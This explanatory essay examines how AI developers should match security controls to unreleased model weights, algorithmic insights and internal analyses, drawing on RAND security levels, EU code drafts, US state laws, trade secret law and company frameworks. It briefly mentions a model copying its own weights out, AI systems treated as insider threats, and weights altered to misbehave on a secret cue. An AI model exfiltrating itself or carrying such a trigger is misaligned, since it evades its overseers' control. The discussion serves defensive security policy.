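# Matching security controls to sensitivity: unreleased AI model weights, algorithmic insights and internal analyses

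## The three kinds of secret and the meaning of risk-based security

Companies that build large AI models keep three kinds of secret. The best known is the model itself, a very large file of numbers that anyone with suitable computers could run. The second is the techniques researchers used to produce it, some of which can be explained in a short conversation. The third is the company's internal records of what the model can do, how it fails and how its successor will probably perform. Spies, criminals and rivals can steal any of these secrets, and careless employees can leak them. Deciding how closely to guard each one requires some terms from information security, most of which are older than modern AI.

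### Weights, insights and analyses

An imaginary developer is four months into training a new language model and has not announced it. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model's *weights* ("model parameters" in European rules), step by step until the model predicts its training data well. The training software regularly saves all the weights to disk so that a crash does not destroy the work, and this saved file is the developer's first secret.

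RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* put the size of leading models in the terabytes and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to the report, the thief would still need computing power to run the model, estimated at the time to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

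The second secret dates from month two. One of the developer's researchers found that a model trained on the hardest material last reached the same test scores with a third less computing. She can state the trick in two sentences. It is an *algorithmic insight*, a non-public technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the report on weights, includes in this category improvements made before and during training, methods that make a finished model more capable, and ways of running a model faster or getting better answers from it. It excludes raw datasets, the weights themselves and anything already public.

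Such tricks add up. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief who steals an insight must still train a model but can apply the insight to every later one, given enough computers, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made any language model they trained far more usable.

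The third secret is an *internal analysis*, a non-public record of how models perform or are expected to perform. Before the developer decides whether to sell access to the model, its safety team tests a saved copy. The team reports that the model gives real help with one step in making a dangerous pathogen, that the safeguards block most such requests, and that eleven phrasings get past them. Forecasts, security findings and the fitted curves a company uses to predict its next model's performance are also internal analyses. Their value to a thief varies more than that of the other two kinds of secret. A table of middling test scores is of little use to anyone, but the eleven phrasings are valuable to someone who wants help with a pathogen and has, or will soon have, access to the model.

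Algorithmic insights and internal analyses can overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as an insight the discovery of a scaling law, a formula relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing. The curve that the imaginary developer fitted to its own training runs is an analysis, but a reader might derive the formula from it, and one slide deck could easily contain both.

### What "unreleased" covers

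Weights are unreleased if the developer has not published them for download, even if people outside the company can use the model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law, requires large AI developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase it leaves undefined. It separately defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. On the natural reading, a developer can deploy a model to millions of people through a website or a programming interface (API) while its weights stay unreleased, because customers send text and get text back, and the weights never leave the developer's servers.

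Nor is there just one file. Training leaves behind a series of snapshots, known as checkpoints, and engineers make further versions, some tuned for particular tasks and some compressed to run cheaply. RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect weights:

- the training run itself;
- research on the trained model;
- the company's own internal use;
- the public API;
- "on-premises" installations, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

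The last of these is easy to forget because the weights are off-site but still unreleased. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is similarly broad. According to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code requires developers to keep an internal register of every device and location that holds the parameters, and to protect the parameters in transit, at rest and in temporary storage.

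Once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, RAND pointed out, guarding particular copies of the weights no longer has any value. But the trick from month two and the report on the pathogen tests may stay secret long after the weights are public. The report may then matter more, because users can run the model without the developer watching.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

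Secrecy is one of three aims of information security that the US standards agency NIST set out in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. *Confidentiality*, or secrecy, means that only authorised people see the information. *Integrity* means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. *Availability* means that the people entitled to use it can reach it promptly and reliably. For each aim, NIST grades the harm from a failure as low, moderate or high, according to whether the effect on the organisation, its assets or individuals would be limited, serious, or "severe or catastrophic".

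All three apply to the imaginary developer. A spy who copies the checkpoint breaches confidentiality. A saboteur who alters the weights so that the model misbehaves on a secret cue breaches integrity. An employee who deletes the pathogen finding from the evaluation report before the directors read it also breaches integrity. A criminal who encrypts the servers and demands a ransom attacks availability.

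Both RAND reports deal with theft and leakage, which are failures of confidentiality, and the choice between uniform and tiered protection is also mostly about confidentiality. *Exfiltration* means moving data out of an organisation without authorisation; the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) extends the term to a model that copies its own weights out. But a developer cannot decide how confidential to keep information without also considering availability. Restricting the evaluation report to five readers makes a leak less likely, but the engineers who could repair the safeguards may never see the eleven phrasings, and that loss of availability would reduce safety.

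### Risk, and spending in proportion to it

NIST's grades measure how bad a failure would be and leave out how likely it is. Risk takes in both. In its glossary, under *risk*, NIST defines the term as a measure of how far a possible event threatens someone, typically a function of the harm the event would do and the likelihood that it will happen. The simplest such function is multiplication:

risk = likelihood × consequence

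Suppose, for illustration, that the weights file has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and that the theft would do $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose also that the evaluation report is ten times as likely to leak, because far more people handle it, but that a leak would do only $20 million of damage. Its expected loss is $2 million a year. A control that costs $3 million a year for either asset and halves the chance of a theft or leak is worth buying for the weights, where it prevents $5 million of expected loss a year, but not for the report, where it prevents only $1 million. If the report contains a working recipe for defeating the safeguards, however, and a leak would do nearer $200 million of damage, the control prevents about $10 million of expected loss a year and is worth buying for the report too.

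Security is *risk-based* when it follows this kind of reasoning. The standard wording in American law is in the United States Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, which requires the head of every federal agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach would cause, and to have policies that "cost-effectively" reduce risks to an acceptable level. The section binds agencies and their contractors' systems, not AI companies as such, but it states the idea well. Risk-based protection aims for an acceptable level of risk rather than zero risk, and it can legitimately take cost into account.

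The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has good figures for the likelihood that a given technique will leak, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues declined to put numbers on the impact of particular thefts. The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that counts only its own will spend too little on security, because if a stolen model helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on others. NIST's definition of the security risks of information systems includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and this broader definition is the relevant one for models with dangerous capabilities.

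### Attacker classes and security levels

The likelihood that an attack succeeds depends on the attacker. A lock that stops a teenager may barely delay an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior advantages behind a single operation. The 2026 report keeps the same definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Prior advantages |
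|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation |
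| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. OC3 is unusual because it groups a disgruntled senior researcher with a criminal gang. RAND put them together because it judged that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the defences only partly overlap.

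The budgets need careful interpretation. A state can reuse hacking tools it has already built, so another operation costs it far less than the tools did. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about one in three. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, spread over all their targets.

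A newer difficulty is that a fixed sum now buys an attacker more skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits hacking exercises that RAND had earlier given to volunteers. The volunteers had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and almost never solved the harder exercises. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, solved every exercise in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. This suggests that an OC1 attacker with $1,000 is a more serious opponent than the one RAND's experts had in mind in 2024. It does not show that a novice can now steal from a well-run company, because the exercises had no defenders watching and responding.

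A *security level* rates a system's defences on the same scale. A system at level 3 can probably thwart an OC3 operation, a system at level 4 most OC4 operations, and so on. To set the requirements for each level, RAND consulted 32 experts and scored 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible each was for each operation class. It then assigned defences against each method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, and adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, and RAND offered them as benchmarks for calibration, not as a complete standard that a company could certify itself against. For level 5, RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority state operations.

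There are now two scales of security levels. The levels for weights are called WSL1 to WSL5 (SL1 to SL5 in older texts), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added ISL1 to ISL5 for insights, with different measures at each level. They say a company might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Neither report provides a scale for internal analyses.

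The imaginary developer has a model weights file of several terabytes, an algorithmic insight that fits in two sentences, and an internal analysis with eleven dangerous lines. It must decide how strong an attacker to plan for in each case, and whether to hold all three to the same standard.

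## What laws, codes and company policies require for each kind of asset

The law partly determines how closely the imaginary developer must guard its secrets. The EU's AI Act applies if the developer offers the model in the European Union, and a Californian law applies if the developer is large enough. To sue a thief, it will have to show a court how it guarded what the thief took. Most of the rules written specifically for AI concern weights. Two drafts of the EU's code of practice included algorithmic insights, but the drafters later removed them from its security provisions and never listed internal analyses among the assets to protect.

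### The EU drafts

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate". Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since a year later.

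The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) addressed the risk of someone obtaining unreleased weights "and associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights" in Commitment 12, with one benchmark for both. Companies were to thwart "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with RAND's security level 3. The draft encouraged level 4 or above for any company that expected states to try to steal its assets.

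RAND had devised that level for weights, and its scale for insights did not yet exist. The draft's detailed measures show the same bias. Measure 12.3 was supposed to protect stored weights and associated assets alike, but most of its items were about weights:

- a registry of every device and location that holds weights;
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's control;
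- encryption of weights in storage and in transit;
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents;
- confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while a chip is working on them.

Two other items could have helped protect an algorithmic insight: storage on dedicated devices that hold nothing less sensitive, and limits on who may enter data centres and "other sensitive working environments". Measure 12.4, on interfaces and access control, listed steps only for weights, although a proposed performance indicator also counted access points to associated assets.

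Measure 12.5 called for background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to weights or associated assets. This was probably the commitment's most useful provision for protecting algorithmic insights, since a researcher can memorize a technique and leave with it.

The protections under Measure 12.6 ran from before training until the company securely deleted the weights or released them openly. Read literally, this would have ended the protection of an insight on the day the company posted the model for download, even if nobody outside the company knew the technique.

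In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the same group of experts, widened the definition of associated assets to "any information critical to the training of the model", and gave training data and training code as examples alongside algorithmic insights. It also made Level 3 a minimum and required companies to guard against AI systems as insiders. The imaginary developer's scaling curve might well have met this definition, since the company uses it to plan training. The company's report on the pathogen tests probably would not have, because nobody needs it to train the model.

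Both drafts had a principle of proportionality that would apply stricter measures to higher tiers of risk. But the tiers described how dangerous a model was, and neither draft had a way to rate one of a model's assets above another.

### What companies and critics asked for

One of the papers sent to ministries and published in the German Bundestag's lobbying register is the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. It criticises the draft's security measures as overly prescriptive, particularly for stored weights and related assets. It asks instead for "more risk-based and outcome-oriented security measures" that reflect "distinctions between the risk profile of covered assets". Technical standards such as ISO 27001 would supply the detail where feasible.

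Microsoft Deutschland GmbH submitted the paper to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft did not rank the assets in the paper. It could have meant that insights need less protection than weights, that they need different protection, or that some insights matter much more than others.

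A group of model providers went further in a joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They wanted Measures 12.3 and 12.4 "removed entirely", arguing that existing law already protects intellectual property, including weights. They also called "algorithmic insights" an unclear concept, objected to mandatory dedicated devices, and warned that disclosing where a company stores its weights would itself create a security risk. Google Germany GmbH filed the paper and sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

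Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the proposed level might be too low for some companies and too high for others. He suggested comparing attackers' estimated budgets with the cost of the intellectual property being protected. If the code's threshold for systemic risk corresponded to a budget of a billion dollars, he thought companies above it should plan to reach level 5 eventually. If the threshold was much lower, the level of protection should be lower too. He called this "a very rough sketch".

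Brundage also came close to asking for more protection of insights and analyses, though he was discussing what companies would have to tell the regulator. He argued that the EU should generally not request details of the methods behind a model's capabilities, or forecasts of future capabilities, until it had shown that it could protect them from theft. A poorly guarded collection of forecasts would help attackers choose whom to hack and what to look for. He was less sure of this recommendation than of almost anything else in his response, because the public also has an interest in knowing what is coming.

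### The final EU code

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out in July 2025. Commitment 6 requires signatories to implement "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". It no longer includes the phrase "associated assets" or a fixed RAND security level.

Each company now writes its own *Security Goal*, a statement of which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal has to cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it has to account for what the company's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. In its report to the regulator, a company describes how far its measures align with guidance such as RAND's report on model weights.

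The new version also loosens the requirements by letting companies replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and by letting them phase in the required measures as a model's capabilities grow. A weak early checkpoint can therefore have lighter protection than the finished model.

Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is sensible for weights, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is available free, but it works less well for insights. Suppose the imaginary developer had first tried its training trick on a small model, much weaker than the best downloadable one. The small model would be exempt, even though the trick would still cut a third off the computing needed for a much larger model. The company would have no duty under Commitment 6 unless it was also developing a stronger,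 non-exempt model, in which case it would have to secure the networks that the two projects shared.

Appendix 4, which contains the detailed measures, keeps many of those in Measures 12.3 and 12.4 but applies them only to "model parameters". Companies encrypt the parameters with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. They also authorise each person and program that needs access, check those authorisations at least every six months, review any software that can reach the parameters, and limit how fast interfaces produce output. Background checks now cover only people who might reach unreleased parameters or the systems that control access to them. The researcher who found the month-two trick would therefore not need a check if she had no way to reach the weights.

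Insights do benefit from the general measures. Companies that follow the appendix use multi-factor authentication, filter email for phishing, install software updates, restrict removable media, train staff to recognise insider threats, and monitor all networks and devices for intruders. These measures make it harder for a hacker to search the company's documents, but they do much less to stop an employee from explaining a technique to her next employer.

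The code's wording better supports the reading that it does not cover insights. Commitment 6 concerns the systemic risks "stemming from their models", and if a thief uses a stolen technique to train a different model, the danger comes from the thief's model. A developer that wants to protect its insights should therefore not count on the code to require it. One can still argue that the code covers insights by implication, because signatories accept that its terms should be interpreted in the light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and because recital 115 mentions algorithms.

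Internal analyses receive the same general protection as other files on the company's network. The code adds some safeguards for material that leaves the company. Outside evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see. Companies must also send evaluation results to the EU's AI Office, which creates another copy to protect.

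There is little evidence that Microsoft caused the removal of insights. The third draft, which came a month after Microsoft sent its request to the ministry, kept insights and added training data and code. Microsoft's next paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the ministry in April, does not repeat the request. The final code treats weights and insights differently only by listing special measures for weights. It does not include the comparison of their risk profiles that Microsoft had asked for.

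The evidence that the joint paper influenced the code is somewhat stronger, but mixed. The drafters removed or changed several things it had criticised, but kept much of what it wanted them to delete. They dropped "algorithmic insights" and the dedicated devices from the security measures, made the registry a "secure internal" one, and changed confidential computing "once available and practical" to confidential computing "as appropriate". Other people may have made the same points. The drafters received 336 survey submissions on the second draft alone, and the European Commission attributed the improvements in the third draft to feedback in general. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported the findings of Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the code. Those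 findings are evidence of pressure, but they do not connect any particular request to these changes. Microsoft later signed the code, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers security much more briefly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Because this includes modification, the framework must address the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy. The law doesn't specify a level of protection or a class of attacker, so two developers could publish very different practices and both comply with the clause.

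This clause does not mention insights or analyses, but they are relevant to another part of the law, which lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then keep the unredacted material for five years. If the imaginary developer removed the eleven phrasings from a published summary of its tests, for example, it would have to keep the full version for five years.

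The original, broader version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, called for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections for frontier models" to reduce the risk from "sophisticated actors", among others. This wording could have covered the systems a model runs on as well as its weights, but it did not clearly cover a training technique or a forecast. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. A company that has to comply should therefore work from the amended act.

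Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This affects how a company should write its policies, because an auditor can test a specific security promise much more easily than a general one.

### Trade secret law

The joint paper argues that existing law already protects intellectual property. Trade secret law provides part of that protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers all kinds of financial, scientific, technical and engineering information, including methods and techniques, in whatever form the owner keeps it. Weights, insights and internal analyses can all qualify if they meet two main conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic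 value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test, which requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep the information secret.

Trade secret law is the only instrument here that plainly covers all three kinds of asset. A company that guards its secrets badly risks losing its case when it sues, but faces no separate penalty. The law requires reasonable protective measures, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a terabyte file of weights and a slide deck don't need the same measures. The law also gives companies a reason to keep evidence of how they protected each asset, such as confidentiality agreements, access lists and markings on documents.

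American trade secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and both limits matter for AI developers. If a rival's researchers find the month-two trick by themselves, the imaginary developer has no claim against them, however well it guarded the idea.

The other limit is that the test is based on economic value, not on how much harm a leak would do to the public. The eleven phrasings that defeat the safeguards could be very dangerous if leaked, yet the company might struggle to show that keeping them secret gives it a commercial advantage. Trade secret law is therefore a poor guide to how much protection that kind of analysis needs.

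### Company frameworks

The largest developers also publish their own policies on dangerous capabilities and change them often. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the versions it examined in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. The commitments below are from those versions, and anyone relying on them should check for later ones.

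All three policies tie security to what a model can do. Anthropic's policy has a series of AI Safety Levels. The security standard for the third, ASL-3, is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, from stealing weights. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, and version 2.2 also excludes sophisticated insiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5, its latest model at the time, under ASL-3. The EU code requires a Security Goal to cover insider threats but does not specify how capable an insider the company must be able to stop.

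Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to guard against the theft of model weights. It aims for security broadly in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls that meet the company's own High standard. That standard describes practices, such as layered defences and strict access management, and does not correspond to a particular RAND level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

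Microsoft had asked the EU to distinguish between assets, but its own policy also starts from the model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating guides the choice of mitigations.

None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a separate security level for algorithmic insights or internal analyses. The companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their training methods and may do so carefully, but outsiders cannot hold them to a level they have not published. A new developer that copied one of these frameworks would still have to work out how to protect its insights and analyses.

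| Instrument | Unreleased weights | Algorithmic insights | Internal analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, second draft (December 2024) | RAND level 3, with detailed measures | RAND level 3, with few detailed measures | Not named |
| EU code, third draft (March 2025) | At least RAND level 3 | At least RAND level 3 | At least RAND level 3 if critical to training |
| EU code, final text (July 2025) | The company's own Security Goal, with detailed measures | General measures only | General measures, plus confidentiality duties for outside evaluators |
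| California SB 53 | Published practices against unauthorised modification or transfer; no set level | No specific security duty; redaction allowed | No specific security duty; redaction allowed |
| US trade secret law | Reasonable measures, as a condition of legal protection | The same | The same, if secrecy gives the analysis economic value |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3: most attackers, but not states that target the company or sophisticated insiders | No separate level | No separate level |
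| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | RAND level 2, 3 or 4, depending on capability | No separate level | No separate level |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The company's High standard for models with High capability | No separate level | No separate level |

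## Whether one standard for all assets can be risk-based

The second draft of the EU code held weights and insights to one benchmark. Microsoft called for more risk-based measures in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, but it did not explain why a single benchmark could not be risk-based. The full argument has four steps:

1. The assets differ in how much harm their theft would do.
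2. They attract different thieves, who use different methods.
3. Controls cost money and slow research down.
4. A developer that protects everything equally therefore spends too much on some assets and too little on others.

The argument also assumes that differences in harm match the division into weights, insights and analyses. If harm varies as much among insights as it does between insights and weights, a developer gains little by sorting its secrets into those three groups.

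### Harm

Of the three assets, only weights can do harm as soon as a thief has computers to run them on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, but potentially without any safeguards. The thief would also not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage a developer to be careful.

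The harm from a stolen insight depends much more on who has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model, and add that a thief who can't afford to train a model may still sell the insight to someone who can. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that many such secrets were worth $100 million each, though they might fill only a few lines of code. He was asking for government help at the time, so he had a reason to choose a striking figure. Still, it is more than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

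Some weights, though, are worth little. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help China much. Internal analyses vary in value at least as widely. The claim about harm therefore holds for typical assets but may not hold for a particular one. A developer can use an asset's type to make a first guess at its sensitivity, but has to check that guess.

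### Thieves

Terrorists and criminals have more use for weights than for most insights, since they can run a model but can't train one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that the public release of weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. The paper also notes that some employees might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. It describes another employee who visits an adversarial country and cannot leave until they share the company's research ideas with officials.

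Techniques for tuning a finished model, or for getting better answers out of it, are an important exception because they often take few resources to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a small team could use them to strengthen a model anyone can download, so these insights may attract the same people as weights do.

The methods of theft differ more clearly. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027, rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets on separate scales. An attacker has to move about two terabytes in under two months to steal the weights, but needs only one kilobyte a month (roughly 170 words of English) from the ten most important kilobytes to steal the secrets. Dean describes the difference as a factor of about a million, although his figures give about two billion. A company can limit how fast data leaves a data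 centre, which makes the theft of two terabytes slow and conspicuous but would not stop someone taking 170 words. Dean thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain the secrets.

### The cost of protection

Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* how security slows AI research. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing up information about models and algorithms means fewer people look at each research problem. He thinks a company in close competition could not tolerate a measure that slowed its work by half or drove its researchers to a rival. Requiring a government security clearance for everyone would not work either, because many essential staff at American AI companies are not citizens.

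The burden also rises steeply with the level of protection. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed about the lower levels, which impose little burden. Level 3 begins to restrict how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates. The experts generally accepted that strong measures were burdensome and that defending against strong attackers required them, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth the disruption.

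Protecting insights usually disrupts more work than protecting weights to the same level. Brundage points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, since even most researchers can send the model text and get text back. A company can therefore restrict access to the file without stopping much work. It can't do the same with a training technique, because the people who use the technique have to know it.

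Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth the slowdown it causes. He reasons that if security slows American research by 10 per cent, the country keeps the lead it gains from working at 90 per cent speed, whereas without security it keeps no lead because rivals steal everything. This compares perfect security with certain theft. Suppose instead that a developer has a 30 per cent chance of losing its lead if it does nothing. A 10 per cent slowdown is then worthwhile only if the added security cuts that chance to below about 22 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.78 is roughly 0.7. Many measures might pass this test, but some might not.

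### Dividing a budget

An example shows how much equal protection can waste. A developer would lose 1,000 if a thief took its weights, 300 for its insights and 20 for its analyses. It has 90 to spend on security. The figures are invented, and the unit could be a million dollars. With no spending, each asset has a 20 per cent chance of theft in a year. Spending *s* on an asset lowers its chance of theft to

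0.2 × e^(−s/20)

so every 14 units of spending roughly halve it.

An even split gives each asset 30 and leaves each with a 4.5 per cent chance of theft, for a total expected loss of about 58.9. The developer spends 30 to protect analyses whose expected loss would be only 4 without protection.

To find a better split, the developer can compare how much one more unit of spending on each asset would reduce the expected loss. At the even split, the reduction is about 2.2 for the weights, 0.7 for the insights and 0.04 for the analyses. The developer should therefore move money towards the weights until no further transfer lowers the total expected loss. The resulting split is 57 for the weights, 33 for the insights and nothing for the analyses, and it lowers the expected loss to about 27.1. An even split would need a budget of about 137 to do as well.

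Now suppose the analyses reveal half of the insights' value, as a deck of detailed training results might. Stealing them would then do damage of 20 plus 150, or 170.

| Spending on weights, insights, analyses | Expected loss if the analyses reveal nothing | Expected loss if they reveal half the insights' value |
|---|---|---|
| Even split: 30, 30, 30 | 58.9 | 65.6 |
| Tiers that ignore the link: 57, 33, 0 | 27.1 | 57.1 |
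| Tiers that allow for the link: 50, 26, 14 | 34.8 | 49.7 |

Tiering still helps if the developer overlooks the link, but it saves only 8.5 of a possible 15.9, about half. Most of the remaining loss comes from the analyses, which the developer left unprotected because losing them seemed likely to do little harm.

The example is a simple version of a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), of the University of Maryland. In their model, each set of information has a potential loss and a probability of a breach, and each extra dollar of security reduces the probability by less than the one before. A company should keep spending on a set until another dollar would save less than a dollar. So it should not always spend the most on the information that is easiest to steal, since that information may be extremely expensive to protect.

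A uniform standard requires the same level of protection for every asset, so the developer must spend more on assets that are harder to protect. Suppose that a unit of spending does half as much for insights as for the other two assets. To hold all three to the same chance of theft, the developer must spend 22.5 on the weights, 45 on the insights and 22.5 on the analyses. This diverts money from the weights, the most valuable asset, to the insights because they are harder to protect, and the expected loss is 85.7. The best split is about 55, 35 and 0, with an expected loss of 41.8.

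*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) works through a longer example, in which a maker of household appliances has twenty sets of information to protect. Of the sets worth $100 million, one with a 60 per cent chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one with an 80 per cent chance gets less, because the example assumes that the first few million dollars fix most of the worst weaknesses. Algorithmic insights probably have both weaknesses that are cheap to fix, as in this example, and weaknesses that are hopelessly expensive to fix, as in Gordon and Loeb's case. A developer can cheaply stop staff from posting techniques in open chat channels, but has no cheap way to keep them from remembering the techniques.

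The same reasoning can lead a company to spend less in total. If the developer in the first example could keep whatever it did not spend, it would spend only 46 on the weights and 22 on the insights. Its expected loss would be 44, which is worse than 27.1 but still better than the even split. If half of every loss fell on other people and the developer ignored that half, it would spend only 40 altogether, and the true expected loss would be 84. When a company asks for "risk-based" measures, a regulator should therefore check whether the company has counted the risk to other people.

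The example also assumes that thieves do not react. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon and Loeb model to cover attackers who switch targets and defences that several targets share. Both changes favour splitting spending more evenly, because a spy who fails to get the weights may try the insights next, and a system that blocks logins with stolen passwords protects all three assets for one price.

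### The case for uniform treatment

A uniform standard is easier to follow and to check. Researchers do not have to decide which tier each new document belongs in, and engineers can run one set of systems. An auditor only has to check whether the developer meets the required level. With tiers, the auditor must also judge whether the developer put each asset in the right tier, and a developer that wants to save money has a motive to classify assets too low.

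Honest mistakes matter too. If the developer in the example confused its insights with its analyses and spent nothing on protecting the insights, the insights alone would have an expected loss of 60, more than all three assets together under the even split. Going by the example, though, the developer would have to confuse the two more than about 70 per cent of the time for tiering to be worse than the even split on average. Spending nothing on the weights would be a far worse error, with an expected loss of over 200.

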